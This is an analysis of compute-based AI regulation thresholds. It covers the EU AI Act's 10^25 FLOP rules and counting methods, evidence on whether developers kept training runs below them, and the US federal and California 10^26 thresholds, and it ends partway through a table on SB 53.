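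| Training auxiliary models, such as those that grade answers | No | Putting more effort into the grader | Updates to the main model still count |
| Exploratory research and failed data experiments | No | Labelling useful work as an experiment | The exception covers only lessons people learn, not weights or data that the model uses |
| Safety tests and other evaluations | No | Testing more | Little need, since regulators want testing |

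The exception for experiments is sensible, because having to count every failed experiment would give developers a reason to do less research. It is also difficult to enforce, because officials need the developer's records to tell a failed run from the first stage of a successful one.

Developers must count every operation equally, whatever its numerical precision. A developer that trains with 8-bit numbers instead of 16-bit ones may finish sooner, but its operation count stays the same.

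Developers can also improve a model by letting it reason for longer when it answers a question. This uses compute after training, so it doesn't count towards 10^25. Erben and colleagues list it, along with synthetic data and models that learn by competing against themselves, as a reason why the link between pre-training compute and capability has weakened. They also point out that DeepSeek was the only company building reasoning models that had shared detailed information about its training methods or compute. They based much of their advice on limited data and informal conversations with employees of AI companies.

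### A student and its teacher

Distillation, in which a smaller student model learns from a larger teacher's outputs, shows how much depends on these exceptions. Suppose a developer trains a student with 100 billion parameters on 10 trillion tokens. The usual formula gives

6 × 10^11 × 10^13 = 6 × 10^24 FLOP,

or 60% of the threshold. Now suppose that a teacher with 500 billion parameters wrote 5 trillion of those tokens, and the developer keeps them private. Writing a token takes about 2 FLOP per parameter instead of 6, so the data adds

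2 × (5 × 10^11) × (5 × 10^12) = 5 × 10^24 FLOP.

The student's total is now 1.1 × 10^25, so its developer must notify the Commission. If the teacher had generated 10 trillion tokens and the developer had discarded half, the total would be 1.6 × 10^25.

If the developer publishes the 5 trillion tokens, the total falls back to 6 × 10^24, although the student model is the same. The European Commission excludes public synthetic data because developers may be unable to tell it from other public data. That is a good reason to exclude text somebody else generated and posted online, but a developer can easily recognise data it generated itself, and the guidelines make no exception for such data.

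The main deterrent is that competitors would get the data free. Generating it would cost about $7 million, assuming $2 per chip-hour and 4 × 10^14 FLOP per second sustained on each chip. Some developers might accept this to avoid the extra duties. Others might try to make the data technically public but hard to find, and the guidelines don't specify how accessible it has to be.

Training the teacher may take far more compute than anything in the student's total. Training it on 15 trillion tokens would take 4.5 × 10^25 FLOP, none of which counts towards the student. This gives developers a reason to put most of their compute into a teacher and sell a cheaper student. The benefit is smaller if the developer also sells the teacher, because it then has duties for that model too. If the teacher never leaves the company, it's less clear whether those duties apply. The Commission treats a model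 as on the market if a company uses it internally for processes "essential for providing a product or service to third parties", but doesn't say whether generating training data for a student qualifies.

The guidelines also don't directly address another common form of distillation. The teacher can read the student's training text and supply its own probabilities for each next token, which the student learns to copy. Doing this for all 10 trillion tokens would take

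2 × (5 × 10^11) × 10^13 = 10^25 FLOP

before the student's own training. The broad rule suggests that this should count, since it contributes to the student's capabilities. But a developer might argue that the teacher is only grading existing text, not generating data.

### One model or two

Under the guidelines, a model's lifecycle begins with the large pre-training run, and anything the same developer does downstream of that run is part of the same model "rather than giving rise to new models". This prevents a developer from stopping at 9 × 10^24 FLOP, calling the next round of training a new model and starting the count again.

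The EU's counting method should also stop a developer from avoiding the threshold by releasing a model below it and then training the model further, since the Commission expects developers to monitor their total compute throughout the model's life. The developer could argue that training after release doesn't count, because a recital in the Act (part of its explanatory introduction) describes cumulative compute as covering work to improve the model "prior to deployment".

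The broad definition is hard to reconcile with the exception for distillation. In an ordinary sense, a student model trained on a teacher's outputs is downstream of the teacher's pre-training run. If the student counts as the same model, it inherits the teacher's systemic-risk status, and excluding the teacher's training compute makes no difference. If it counts as a new model, its compute is counted separately, and the total leaves out most of the compute behind it. The Commission lists distillation among the techniques that make models hard to tell apart, but doesn't say whether a distilled student is the same model or a new one.

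Whether a student model counts as a new model probably depends on where its weights came from. A student that starts from new weights and learns from 10 trillion tokens has had its own large pre-training run, so it is probably a new model. If the developer instead removes parts of the teacher and retrains the rest, the result is probably still the same model. The counting rules support this distinction, because a developer that starts from existing weights must include the compute used to train them. Developers therefore have an incentive to train students from scratch, even when shrinking the teacher would be cheaper.

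The European Commission's pages show no change to these rules since July 2025. In May 2026, its download page for the *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) still gave the July 2025 publication date and mentioned no new version. Mayer Brown's *EU AI Act News* (2026) dates the guidelines to both April 28 and July 18, 2026, which could suggest a revision, but it describes the 2025 criteria.

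### An error of 30%

Developers may choose any method of estimating their total, as long as they believe it is accurate to within 30% of the figure they report. They can work from parameters and tokens or from chip use. A developer whose estimate is 9.0 × 10^24 could therefore have a true total as high as

1.3 × 9.0 × 10^24 = 1.17 × 10^25 FLOP.

To be sure of staying below 10^25, a developer would need an estimate of no more than about 7.7 × 10^24. The margin of error applies in both directions, so a model estimated at 1.4 × 10^25 could actually be just under the threshold.

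A developer with two defensible estimates, one on either side of the threshold, has a reason to prefer the lower one. Developers must record their assumptions and uncertainties. The Commission allows a generous margin of error, partly because developers have to estimate compute before training ends. After training, they can replace the forecast with an estimate based on records, and a figure of 9.0 × 10^24 FLOP from chip logs is much more convincing than the same figure from a plan.

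A developer below the threshold doesn't have to notify the Commission, so officials won't automatically see its estimate of training compute. Most developers must include their computing resources in technical documentation that officials can request. Open-source developers below the threshold don't have to keep this documentation, but outsiders can at least download their models and count the parameters.

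### Checking the figures

Erben and colleagues suggest comparing the results of the two estimation methods. Suppose a developer reports 6.3 × 10^24 FLOP, calculated from parameters and tokens, but according to its records, it ran 10,000 chips for 25 days at 4 × 10^14 FLOP per second each. That comes to about 8.6 × 10^24 FLOP, so officials could ask what the other 2.3 × 10^24 were for. There might be an innocent explanation, such as a failed run.

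This comparison can't reveal a training run that a developer has left out altogether. To find such runs, the study considers protecting whistleblowers and monitoring large computing clusters. The EU has since set up a channel for whistleblowers, but the AI Office, the part of the Commission responsible for these rules, may not have enough people to check what it receives. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* cites a report by the organisation Pour Demain that found the office's projected staffing inadequate and recommended at least 160 people to supervise general-purpose models by 2030.

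Outsiders could help if they knew which models the Commission had placed in the systemic-risk class. Article 52(6), as reproduced by the law firm Hannes Snellman, requires the Commission to publish a list of these models and keep it up to date, while protecting trade secrets. There is no sign that it has done so. The April 2026 version of its main page for developers, *Guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models*, explains how to submit a notification but doesn't mention a list. Neither does the July press release that announced the start of enforcement. A list may still exist, but either page would be an obvious place to link to it.

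The European Commission gained its enforcement powers on August 2, 2026, and can now demand information, examine models, order developers to reduce risks, impose fines and have a model withdrawn. It planned to use these powers sparingly. Its first choice was "technical compliance dialogues" with developers, with formal powers available if those fell short, according to *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations for providers*. The Commission also announced complaint and whistleblower tools and a scientific panel of 60 independent experts in *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026).

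The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on August 24, according to *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* by Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents AI developers in the EU. The requests went to more than 30 companies, according to GRIP's *EU requests leading AI companies to detail security and copyright practices*. In Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*, Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, confirmed that the office had used its powers to request information for the first time and said the questions concerned cybersecurity, safety and copyright.

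Mätzler reports that developers of systemic-risk models received additional questions about their Article 55 duties, so the AI Office must have a working list of them, whether or not it has published one. None of these accounts mentions a fine, or a check on whether a developer just below 10^25 FLOP had counted its training compute correctly.

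## Whether developers have kept training runs below the EU threshold

Public data on training compute doesn't show that any developer has kept a run below 10^25 FLOP to avoid the EU's stricter duties, but it is too imprecise to rule this out. Outsiders depend mostly on Epoch AI's estimates, which could easily be wrong by a factor of two for many large models. Epoch's latest known count of models above the threshold is from mid-2025, just before the duties began to apply on August 2, 2025.

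### What avoidance would look like

If many developers were keeping training runs below the EU threshold on purpose, their models would cluster just under 10^25 FLOP, as French firms cluster at 49 employees because more regulations apply at 50. The cluster should appear only among models planned after December 2023, when EU negotiators agreed on the threshold. It should also be densest among companies that sell in the EU and have no other model above the threshold. OpenAI and Google need a compliance programme for their largest models anyway, so they gain little by keeping one more model out of the stricter class.

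Any high compute threshold will have more models below it than above it, with or without a law, so a surplus of smaller models does not show that developers are deliberately staying below the EU threshold. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) finds a fairly constant pattern since 2010, with a few models near the largest run of the day and many far below it. In a typical year, only three notable models used more than a tenth as much compute as the largest.

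What matters is the number of models right next to the threshold. Epoch AI lists 23 models with estimates between 10^25 and 10^26 FLOP. If models were equally common just below the threshold, on a logarithmic scale, the range from 8 × 10^24 to 10^25 would contain about

23 × log10(10/8) ≈ 2.2 models

from more than two years of releases. Chance alone would put five or more models there about one time in 13, and six or more about one time in 40. Two or three developers could have trimmed their runs without leaving a visible trace.

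Comparing models from before and after the rule is also difficult because too few came before it to establish what was normal. Developers had announced only four of the models on Epoch AI's list before the negotiators' deal: GPT-4, GPT-4 Turbo, Inflection-2 and Gemini 1.0 Ultra.

The EU's counting method would also spread out any cluster of models just below the threshold. It includes the compute used to generate private synthetic data, which the usual formula leaves out, so an outsider could estimate 7 × 10^24 FLOP for a model that the EU would count at 9.9 × 10^24. A cautious developer would also leave room for the 30% error that the Commission allows, and plan for about 7.7 × 10^24.

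### Three ways to estimate compute

Epoch AI uses a developer's own figure for training compute when there is one. Otherwise it prefers the formula 6 × N × D, where N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. The formula works well for models whose developers publish both numbers.

The second method starts from the hardware. Epoch AI's *Estimation* gives the example of ImageGPT, an image model that OpenAI trained for roughly 2,500 days of work by a single V100 chip. The V100's peak speed is 1.25 × 10^14 FLOP per second, but chips in large training runs usually reach only 30% to 50% of their peak, because they spend time waiting for data. With 30%, the estimate is

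2,500 × 86,400 × (1.25 × 10^14) × 0.3 = 8.1 × 10^21 FLOP.

Near a threshold, the assumed percentage can change which side an estimate falls on. If Epoch AI assumed 40% for a run and estimated 9 × 10^24 FLOP, the true figure would be 6.8 × 10^24 if the actual percentage were 30%, and 1.1 × 10^25 if it were 50%.

When a developer publishes almost nothing, Epoch AI estimates training compute from benchmark scores. It collects models with known compute, fits a curve for each benchmark that relates score to compute, and uses the curve to estimate how much compute a model with a given score would normally have needed. The final estimate is the median across benchmarks. To check the method, Epoch AI removed models with known compute from the data and estimated their compute from the remaining models. The table gives five of the results. For Llama 3 70B, Epoch AI removed the whole Llama 3 family,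 which made the test harder.

| Model | Known compute (10^24 FLOP) | Estimate from benchmarks (10^24 FLOP) | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V2 | 1.0 | 4.6 | 4.6 times too high |
| Qwen2 | 3.0 | 3.4 | 1.1 times too high |
| Llama 3 70B | 6.3 | 20 | 3.2 times too high |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 7.9 | 15 | 1.9 times too high |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 38 | 26 | 1.5 times too low |

The estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average, with a 90% range from 1.1 to 5.0. The true value behind an estimate of 9 × 10^24 FLOP could therefore be anywhere from about 4 × 10^24 to 2 × 10^25, and some errors will be larger.

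Llama 3 70B and Qwen2.5 72B were the two models in the table closest to the threshold from below, but the method's estimates for both were well above it. One likely reason is that a developer with better data or a better design gets a higher score from the same number of operations, so the curve implies a larger training run than the one that took place.

Errors of this size would hide a real cluster of models just below the threshold. Suppose 20 models were each trained with exactly 9 × 10^24 FLOP, and the errors in their compute estimates follow a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, with the average size Epoch AI found. About nine would get estimates above the threshold, and only about two would get estimates between 8 × 10^24 and 10^25 FLOP.

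The method also doesn't cover many of the leading models released since the EU's duties began. Epoch AI doesn't apply it to "reasoning" models, which work through a problem at length before they answer, because their scores depend partly on compute used after training.

Epoch AI's database records training compute for only 1,429 of its 3,731 models (38%), and the percentage of peak speed that the chips reached for only 63. Its best confidence rating means that the true value is probably within a factor of three. Estimates should be much closer than that for models with published parameter and token counts, so a serious test for bunching would have to use only those models. It would miss any developer who kept a run below the threshold and published nothing about it.

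### Thirty-three models above the threshold

In mid-2025, Epoch AI counted 33 publicly announced models that had probably taken at least 10^25 FLOP to train. It had searched recent releases from the leading companies, benchmark rankings, and the most-downloaded large models on Hugging Face. It rated only nine of the 33 estimates as high-precision. The table groups the models by estimated compute.

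| Estimated compute (10^25 FLOP) | Models | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 to 1.2 | 6 | Mistral Large, Pangu Ultra, Inflection-2 |
| 1.6 to 2.5 | 7 | GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus, Nemotron-4 340B |
| 3.0 to 3.8 | 6 | Llama 3.1 405B, GPT-4o, Grok-2 |
| 5.0 to 6.4 | 4 | Gemini 1.0 Ultra, GPT-4.5 |
| Above 10 | 2 | Claude Opus 4, Grok-3 |
| No figure | 8 | o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Sora |

Six models fall just above the threshold, between 1.0 and 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP, where an even spread would put about two. Taken at face value, this is evidence against developers avoiding the threshold, since the developers of these models could have stayed below it most easily.

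But it is weak evidence, because hardly any of the six models is a good test. Inflection AI announced Inflection-2 in November 2023, before the EU had settled on a threshold. Three others come from Chinese and Saudi companies that may do little business in the EU. Epoch AI calculated 8.4 × 10^24 for Inflection-2.5, which is below the threshold, then raised the figure to 10^25 because the model outperformed Inflection-2 and had probably taken at least as much compute. That leaves Mistral Large, which comes from a French company. Epoch AI derived the model's figure from the reported training cost and one cloud provider's rental prices.

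Epoch AI also identified 22 models that it believed were trained with less than 10^25 FLOP, but it couldn't rule out that they had exceeded that amount. If models are clustered just below the threshold, they would be among these 22. For some, the range of plausible estimates extends across the threshold. Epoch AI had no estimate for the others, but suspected a large training run because of the model's ranking and the developer's resources.

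### Models close to the threshold

The table lists four models that developers announced after the EU deal and that probably took less than 10^25 FLOP.

| Model | Developer and date | Training compute | Share of threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B | Meta, April 2024 | 6.3 × 10^24 | 63% |
| Qwen2.5 72B | Alibaba, September 2024 | 7.9 × 10^24 | 79% |
| Movie Gen | Meta, October 2024 | Slightly under 10^25 | Just under 100% |
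| DeepSeek-V3 | DeepSeek, December 2024 | About 3.3 × 10^24 | 33% |

Meta is unlikely to have deliberately kept its training runs below the threshold. Three months after releasing Llama 3 70B, it released Llama 3.1 405B, which took nearly four times the threshold compute. Movie Gen, which generates video, is closer to 10^25 than any other model in the table, but Meta presented it as research and did not offer it to the public at the time. The EU's duties begin when a company places a model on the market, so Meta had no need to limit the run.

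Qwen2.5 72B is the most plausible case of a developer keeping a run below the threshold. Alibaba released it a month after the AI Act entered into force, had the money for a larger run, and would have crossed the threshold by training the same model on about 23 trillion tokens instead of 18 trillion. But Alibaba used 2.6 times as much compute as it had for the previous generation's 72-billion-parameter model, which doesn't look like restraint. US export rules also limited the chips it could buy. The model's training compute, 7.9 × 10^24 FLOP, is close to the cautious target of 7.7 × 10^24 that allows for the Commission's 30% margin, but this must be a coincidence because the Commission published that margin ten months after the release.

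DeepSeek-V3's training compute is too far below the threshold to suggest avoidance, and DeepSeek's chips and efficiency explain the size of the run well. If each of its 2,048 H800 chips sustained 4 × 10^14 FLOP per second, the run would have taken about 47 days, and a run of 10^25 FLOP would have taken about 141 days. DeepSeek also needed less compute for a given result. Epoch AI's *Top 10 Data Insights and Gradient Updates of 2025* (2025) puts V3's compute at a tenth of that of Llama 3, the next best open model, and attributes the saving to three design changes, including a better version of "mixture of experts", in which a model uses only some of its parameters on each token.

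DeepSeek's newer models could be closer to the threshold. The V4-Pro model in *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) uses 49 billion parameters on each token, so by the usual formula it would reach the threshold at 34 trillion training tokens. That September, *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) reported that a smaller model, using only 8 or 16 billion parameters per token, had matched V4-Pro's overall performance before post-training. With the same number of tokens, such a model would need between a sixth and a third of V4-Pro's compute. Savings that large give a company reason to train smaller models even without an EU threshold.

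Budgets can also cause training runs to cluster near 10^25 FLOP. At $2 per chip-hour and the same chip speed, a run of that size costs about $14 million. Google can easily afford that, but it is a large expense for a startup such as China's 01.AI, whose Yi-Lightning model Epoch AI also places just under the threshold. Companies with $5 million to $14 million to spend on a run would use about 4 × 10^24 to 10^25 FLOP even if the AI Act had no influence on them.

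The largest developers have meanwhile trained models far above the threshold. Epoch AI estimates that training xAI's Grok 4 took about 5 × 10^26 FLOP, fifty times the threshold. If any developer is deliberately keeping training runs below 10^25 FLOP, it is probably one well behind the leaders.

### Why GPT-5 took less compute than GPT-4.5

OpenAI used to increase training compute about a hundredfold with each full generation of GPT. It broke this pattern in August 2025 with GPT-5, which probably took less compute to train than GPT-4.5, released six months earlier. The EU's duties also took effect in August, so the drop could look like a response to regulation.

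Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) attributes the drop to a change in how developers train models. Developers first pre-train a model on huge amounts of text, then refine it in post-training. Until 2024, most developers of language models used about 100 times as much compute for pre-training as for post-training. Around September 2024, they found much better ways to use reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and the developer adjusts it towards the attempts that succeed. Epoch AI roughly estimates that these methods let a developer reach the same performance with a tenth of the pre-training compute. In its illustration, a developer who spends $20 million on pre-training and $2 million on the new post-training gets the performance that previously took $200 million of pre-training and $2 million of post-training.

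OpenAI could in principle have applied the new methods to a model as large as GPT-4.5. Epoch AI argues that this would have taken more time, experiments and training data than OpenAI had, while Anthropic was beating it at coding and customers had been expecting a GPT-5 since 2023. Josh You, an analyst at Epoch AI, gave a similar explanation in Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, saying he believed OpenAI had judged GPT-4.5 worse at coding than a smaller Anthropic model. Both accounts are outsiders' inferences about OpenAI's reasons, and both come from Epoch AI.

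Even so, the commercial explanation is much better than the regulatory one. Eight of the 33 models on Epoch AI's list were already OpenAI's, so a smaller GPT-5 would not have freed the company from the stricter duties. Moving effort to reinforcement learning doesn't avoid the EU's 10^25 threshold either, because that training changes the model's parameters and so counts towards the total. Epoch AI also expected GPT-6 to take more compute than GPT-4.5, which makes sense if OpenAI was short of time and data in 2025, but not if it was trying to keep its training runs small.

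Epoch AI thinks that OpenAI probably used more total compute, including experiments, to develop GPT-5 than GPT-4.5. The EU exempts most experiments, so a higher total could mean that OpenAI moved work into the exempt category. It could also be unrelated to the exemption, since press reports indicate that experiments already took most of OpenAI's compute in 2024, and the Commission published the final exemption only weeks before GPT-5 came out.

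*Beyond Training* (2026), a survey of ways to regulate the compute that models use to answer questions, lists four techniques for building a highly capable model below a compute threshold. The techniques, which come from earlier work by Pistillo and Villalobos, are fine-tuning a smaller model, reusing parts of existing models, expanding a model, and spending unusually large amounts of compute on answers. The EU counts the compute used to train any weights a developer starts from, so the first three help a developer stay below the threshold only if they save compute overall. The EU doesn't count the compute used in the fourth, but that technique also makes models better at mathematics and programming, so developers would have reason to use it even without a threshold.

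### How strong the evidence is

Almost the only reason to suspect that developers have kept training runs below the EU threshold is that they have an incentive to. The compute used for the models nearest the threshold has ordinary explanations, and OpenAI, where compute fell most clearly, had little to gain from avoiding the threshold. But the data are so poor that a handful of smaller developers could have limited their training runs to stay below it without anyone noticing.

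Better data from developers would not fully solve the problem. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) points out that the EU, like the United States and Britain, has relied on developers' self-reported compute figures. Anyone can count the parameters of a downloadable model, but only the developer knows how many tokens it was trained on. A company whose run took 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP could report a figure below the threshold by leaving out a tenth of the tokens, much as French employers left out a worker or two.

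The Commission could learn more by asking companies just below 10^25 FLOP for their original training plans as well as their final totals. If a company had planned a run of 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP and cut it to 9 × 10^24 after consulting its lawyers, that would be far stronger evidence of staying below the threshold on purpose than any pattern in Epoch AI's database. Plans from companies that don't sell in the EU would be a useful comparison, if those companies were willing to share them.

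### Lobbying to raise the threshold

At least one large company has openly tried to raise the threshold. *Key concerns with the General-Purpose AI Guidelines under the EU AI Act*, a paper in the German parliament's lobby register, recommends a threshold of 10^26 FLOP, ideally adopted before the duties took effect in August 2025. The paper has no named author, but Lobbyregister's *EU Verordnung zur Festlegung harmonisierter Vorschriften für künstliche Intelligenz (KI Verordnung)* (2025) attributes it to Microsoft Deutschland GmbH, Microsoft's German subsidiary, which sent it to the economy ministry on June 23, 2025.

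Microsoft argued that the 10^25 threshold was too blunt and would cover less capable models than legislators had intended. Of the 25 models above 10^25 for which Epoch AI gave a figure, only Claude Opus 4 and Grok-3 were also above 10^26, so raising the threshold to 10^26 would have removed the presumption of systemic risk from the other 23.

Microsoft also wanted the Commission to stop counting the compute used to generate synthetic data. It said that developers rarely use a whole synthetic dataset and can't isolate the compute behind the part they keep. The Commission instead removed the need to isolate it by also counting the compute used to generate discarded samples.

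Microsoft's third objection was to a proposal in the draft guidelines that could have made a company responsible for a systemic-risk model if it modified another company's model and their combined compute exceeded 10^25 FLOP. Microsoft warned of "perverse incentives", since a company might skip a small safety improvement to stay below the threshold. The final guidelines don't include this rule, though not necessarily because of Microsoft's argument.

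In that warning, Microsoft came close to saying that the threshold would change what companies build. But the company wanted the rule changed, and its prediction was about other firms' small modifications rather than the size of a main training run. Microsoft didn't say that it had held back a run of its own.

The threshold was still 10^25 FLOP in September 2026, according to *Beyond Training*. Microsoft has asked for a higher one, and *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* cites another recommendation to raise it to 10^26, combined with regular reviews. The reviews may matter more than the new number, because Epoch AI projected in May 2025 that about 30 notable models would exceed 10^26 FLOP by the start of 2027, nearly as many as it had found above 10^25 when Microsoft made its request.

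## The 10^26 threshold in US federal and state rules

The 10^26 figure that Microsoft wanted from the EU was already familiar in the United States. President Biden's Executive Order 14110, of October 30, 2023, required companies to report to the government on models trained with more than 10^26 operations. President Trump revoked the order less than 15 months later, but California and New York have since put the same number into state law. The repeal gives researchers a date on which a duty based on training compute ended, which the EU does not yet have.

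### Executive Order 14110

The order required the Commerce Department to collect information from companies developing, or intending to develop, "dual-use foundation models". These are large general-purpose models that could seriously threaten security, for example by helping non-experts make biological weapons. Companies had to report their training plans, who held the model's weights, how they protected those weights, and the results of red-teaming, in which testers try to make a model misbehave (Federal Register, 2023).

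Commerce was supposed to define which models and computing clusters the duty covered. Until it did, the order set its own limits.

| What a company had to report | Limit |
|---|---|
| A model trained on ordinary data | More than 10^26 operations |
| A model trained mainly on biological sequences, such as DNA | More than 10^23 operations |
| A computing cluster in one data centre | Links faster than 100 gigabits per second and a theoretical speed of 10^20 operations per second |

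The limits count integer operations as well as floating-point ones, so a developer couldn't avoid them by switching to integer arithmetic. A cluster that just reached the limit would contain about 100,000 Nvidia H100 chips, measured by their speed on 16-bit operations. At 40% of its theoretical speed, it would perform 10^26 operations in 29 days.

When Biden signed the order, 10^26 was higher than the training compute of any known model. GPT-4 had taken about a fifth as much, and Gemini 1.0 Ultra, which Google announced that December, took about half. Nearly a year later, Commerce cited Epoch AI in writing that the threshold still "exceeds all or virtually all models in use". The order doesn't explain the choice of number, but it required developers to report plans as well as results, and a threshold above every existing model suits a government that wants early warning of the next generation.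 The EU's negotiators instead set their threshold just below the training compute of the leading models.

The biological limit was a thousand times lower, and models soon passed it. The American startup EvolutionaryScale said it used just over 10^24 FLOP, about ten times the limit, to train its largest ESM3 protein model, announced in June 2024.

### What companies reported

The Bureau of Industry and Security sent companies a mandatory survey on January 26, 2024, under the Defense Production Act, a Korean War-era law that lets the president demand information from industry. Akin Gump's *White House Announces New Rules Requiring Tech Companies to Inform Government* (2024) reports that Commerce Secretary Raimondo described the plan in a talk at Stanford.

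The public still doesn't know which companies answered or what they reported. The Defense Production Act makes the answers confidential, and the Bureau didn't name the companies. In the Federal Register (2024), it later estimated only that between zero and 15 companies exceeded the thresholds for models and clusters.

That September 11, 2024 notice proposed replacing the single survey with quarterly reports. A company would have had to notify the Bureau of any training run above 10^26 operations that it was conducting or planned to start within six months, and then answer the Bureau's questions within 30 days. For seven quarters after such a notification, it would have had to confirm each quarter if it had nothing to report.

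This design would have made threshold gaming easier to detect. A company that planned a run of 1.1 × 10^26 operations and then cut it to 9.5 × 10^25 might already have reported the larger plan. Officials would then have had the kind of record the EU lacks, although they would have had to keep it confidential.

The proposal also fixed a weakness in the cluster limit. The order's limit applied only to clusters at a single site, so a company could have stayed below it by splitting its chips between two data centres. The Bureau dropped the single-site condition but raised the minimum link speed to 300 gigabits per second, which would have exempted clusters with slower links.

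Pistillo and Villalobos (2025), in *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes*, point out that the order left it unclear whether fine-tuning counted, so a developer might train a model to just under 10^26 operations and then improve it with a further round. The proposed rule only partly resolved this by defining training to include fine-tuning. It applied to "any AI model training run" above the limit, without explaining whether to add successive runs together. A developer that used 8 × 10^25 operations for pre-training and 4 × 10^25 in a later run could have argued that neither was large enough to report.

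AI developers didn't object to the basic idea. Bullock (2024) writes in *Commerce Just Proposed the Most Significant Federal AI Regulation to Date* that Anthropic asked for reports every six months instead of every three, and that OpenAI wanted the Bureau to collect only standardised information relevant to national security. Bullock expected some version of the rule to take effect unless the next administration scrapped it. The Bureau hadn't finalised it when Trump took office.

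### A limit on exporting model weights

In its last week, the Biden administration also applied the 10^26 threshold to exports. The AI diffusion rule, issued on January 15, 2025, was mainly about chips, but it also required a licence to send abroad the weights of closed-weight models (those whose developers don't publish the parameters) trained with more than 10^26 operations. The Bureau of Industry and Security considered training compute a reasonable proxy for a model's performance, according to Perkins Coie's *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework*.

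The threshold would also have risen automatically, because the rule exempted any model trained with less compute than the most advanced model with published weights, as the National Law Review explains. If one company had published a model trained with 3 × 10^26 operations, every closed model below that figure would have been exempt. This makes sense, because there is little point in restricting weights when foreigners can download something as good. But it would have given closed developers a reason to want a competitor to publish a very large model.

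The Trump administration revoked the executive order on January 20, 2025, but it never formally repealed the diffusion rule. On May 13, the Commerce Department announced in a press release that it would rescind the rule and would not enforce it in the meantime. A year later, the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, decided that this announcement was a rule that Commerce should have submitted to Congress. The diffusion rule therefore remains legally in effect, according to the law firm Pillsbury (2026), which advised exporters of model weights to keep checking whether it covered them. AGORA, a database of AI laws, lists the rule as "now defunct" in *AI Diffusion Rule (US BIS)* (2025).

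### After the repeal

If the executive order had held back training runs, models would have stayed just below 10^26 FLOP while it was in force and passed that figure after it ended. At first sight, the dates fit this pattern. Pistillo and Villalobos knew of no model above the threshold on December 30, 2024. In February 2025, the month after the repeal, xAI released Grok-3, the first model that Epoch AI estimates was trained with more than 10^26 FLOP. Grok-3 also came later than the trend suggested. Training compute was growing four- to fivefold a year, so the largest run should have reached the threshold, about double Gemini 1.0 Ultra's level, by about the middle of 2024.

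But xAI did most of the training before the repeal. Its owner, Elon Musk, announced in early January 2025 that Grok-3's pre-training was complete, so at least one company passed the threshold while the order was in force. Epoch AI's list from mid-2025 also shows no sign of models bunching just below the threshold. No model on it has an estimate between 6.4 × 10^25 and 10^26 FLOP, where a developer avoiding the order would have stopped, though one or two of the eight models without estimates could belong there. The delay probably had more to do with hardware, since a run that takes 29 days on 100,000 H100s takes almost four months on 25,000.

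Avoiding the duty would also have saved companies very little work. The Bureau estimated that quarterly reporting would take 5,000 hours a year in total. Spread over 15 companies, that is 333 hours each, about a sixth of one employee's working year. Harned's *Technological Challenges for Regulatory Thresholds of AI Compute* cites an estimate by Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, that training a model with 10^26 FLOP would cost $70 million to $100 million. A company spending that much would be very unlikely to build a weaker model to save a few hundred hours of paperwork, though it might have wanted to keep its plans from officials.

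We can learn even less from the repeal about disclosure. The reports had been confidential, so ending them didn't reduce what the public could see. The government kept some access through voluntary agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI that let federal testers examine major new models. These agreements didn't require public disclosure or include every leading developer, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

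In February 2025, Anthropic voluntarily told Ethan Mollick, a Wharton professor who writes about AI, that its new Claude 3.7 Sonnet would not count as a 10^26 FLOP model and had cost a few tens of millions of dollars to train. At Clark's prices, $30 million would pay for 3 to 4 × 10^25 FLOP. Nothing suggests that Anthropic had made the model smaller to stay under a threshold. The reporting duty had already ended, though the pending threshold for exporting weights still gave the company some legal reason to care about the figure. Anthropic also said that its future models would be much bigger, and three months later it released Claude Opus 4, which Epoch AI places above 10^26.

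### California's vetoed bill

California's SB 1047 would have placed much heavier duties on developers than the executive order did. But its final version combined the 10^26 threshold with a $100 million cost test, so at Clark's prices a model that barely passed 10^26 would not have been covered. At $70 million per 10^26 FLOP, for example, the bill would have applied only above about 1.4 × 10^26. If computing had then become half as expensive, the effective threshold would have risen to about 2.9 × 10^26 without the legislature voting to change it.

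An earlier draft also covered models trained with less compute if developers could expect them to perform as well as a 2024 model trained with 10^26 FLOP. This provision would have mattered more each year as algorithms improved. *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance* cites research finding that algorithmic progress improves language models as much as doubling their training compute every nine months would. At that rate, a developer in December 2026 could match a 10^26 model from September 2024 with about 1.25 × 10^25 FLOP. But developers would have had to predict a model's benchmark results to find out whether the law applied.

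Under SB 1047, a company that fine-tuned a covered model with at least 3 × 10^25 FLOP, at a cost of more than $10 million, would also have created a new covered model. Other rules and proposals set the limit as a share of the original training compute. The EU uses a third, and the diffusion rule let approved data centres abroad fine-tune controlled models with up to a quarter. Pistillo and Villalobos recommend counting fine-tuning once it exceeds 15%, because they found that performance improves by a statistically significant amount, roughly 2%, at about that point. A fixed limit such as SB 1047's becomes stricter for larger models, since 3 × 10^25 FLOP is 30% of a 10^26 run but only 6% of a run five times as large.

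Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on September 29, 2024. In his veto message he asked whether regulators should rely on cost and compute or "evaluate the system's actual risks regardless of these factors". Exactly a year later, he approved a narrower law that uses the same compute threshold.

### A revenue test for the heavier duties

The new law, SB 53, defines a frontier model as a foundation model trained with more than 10^26 integer or floating-point operations. The total includes later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, which the federal rules left unclear. Anyone who trains or starts to train such a model is a "frontier developer". A "large frontier developer" is a frontier developer that, together with its affiliates, had more than $500 million in gross revenue in the previous calendar year. The table is based on the text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025).

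| Duty under SB 53 | Frontier developer | Large frontier developer |
|---|---|---|
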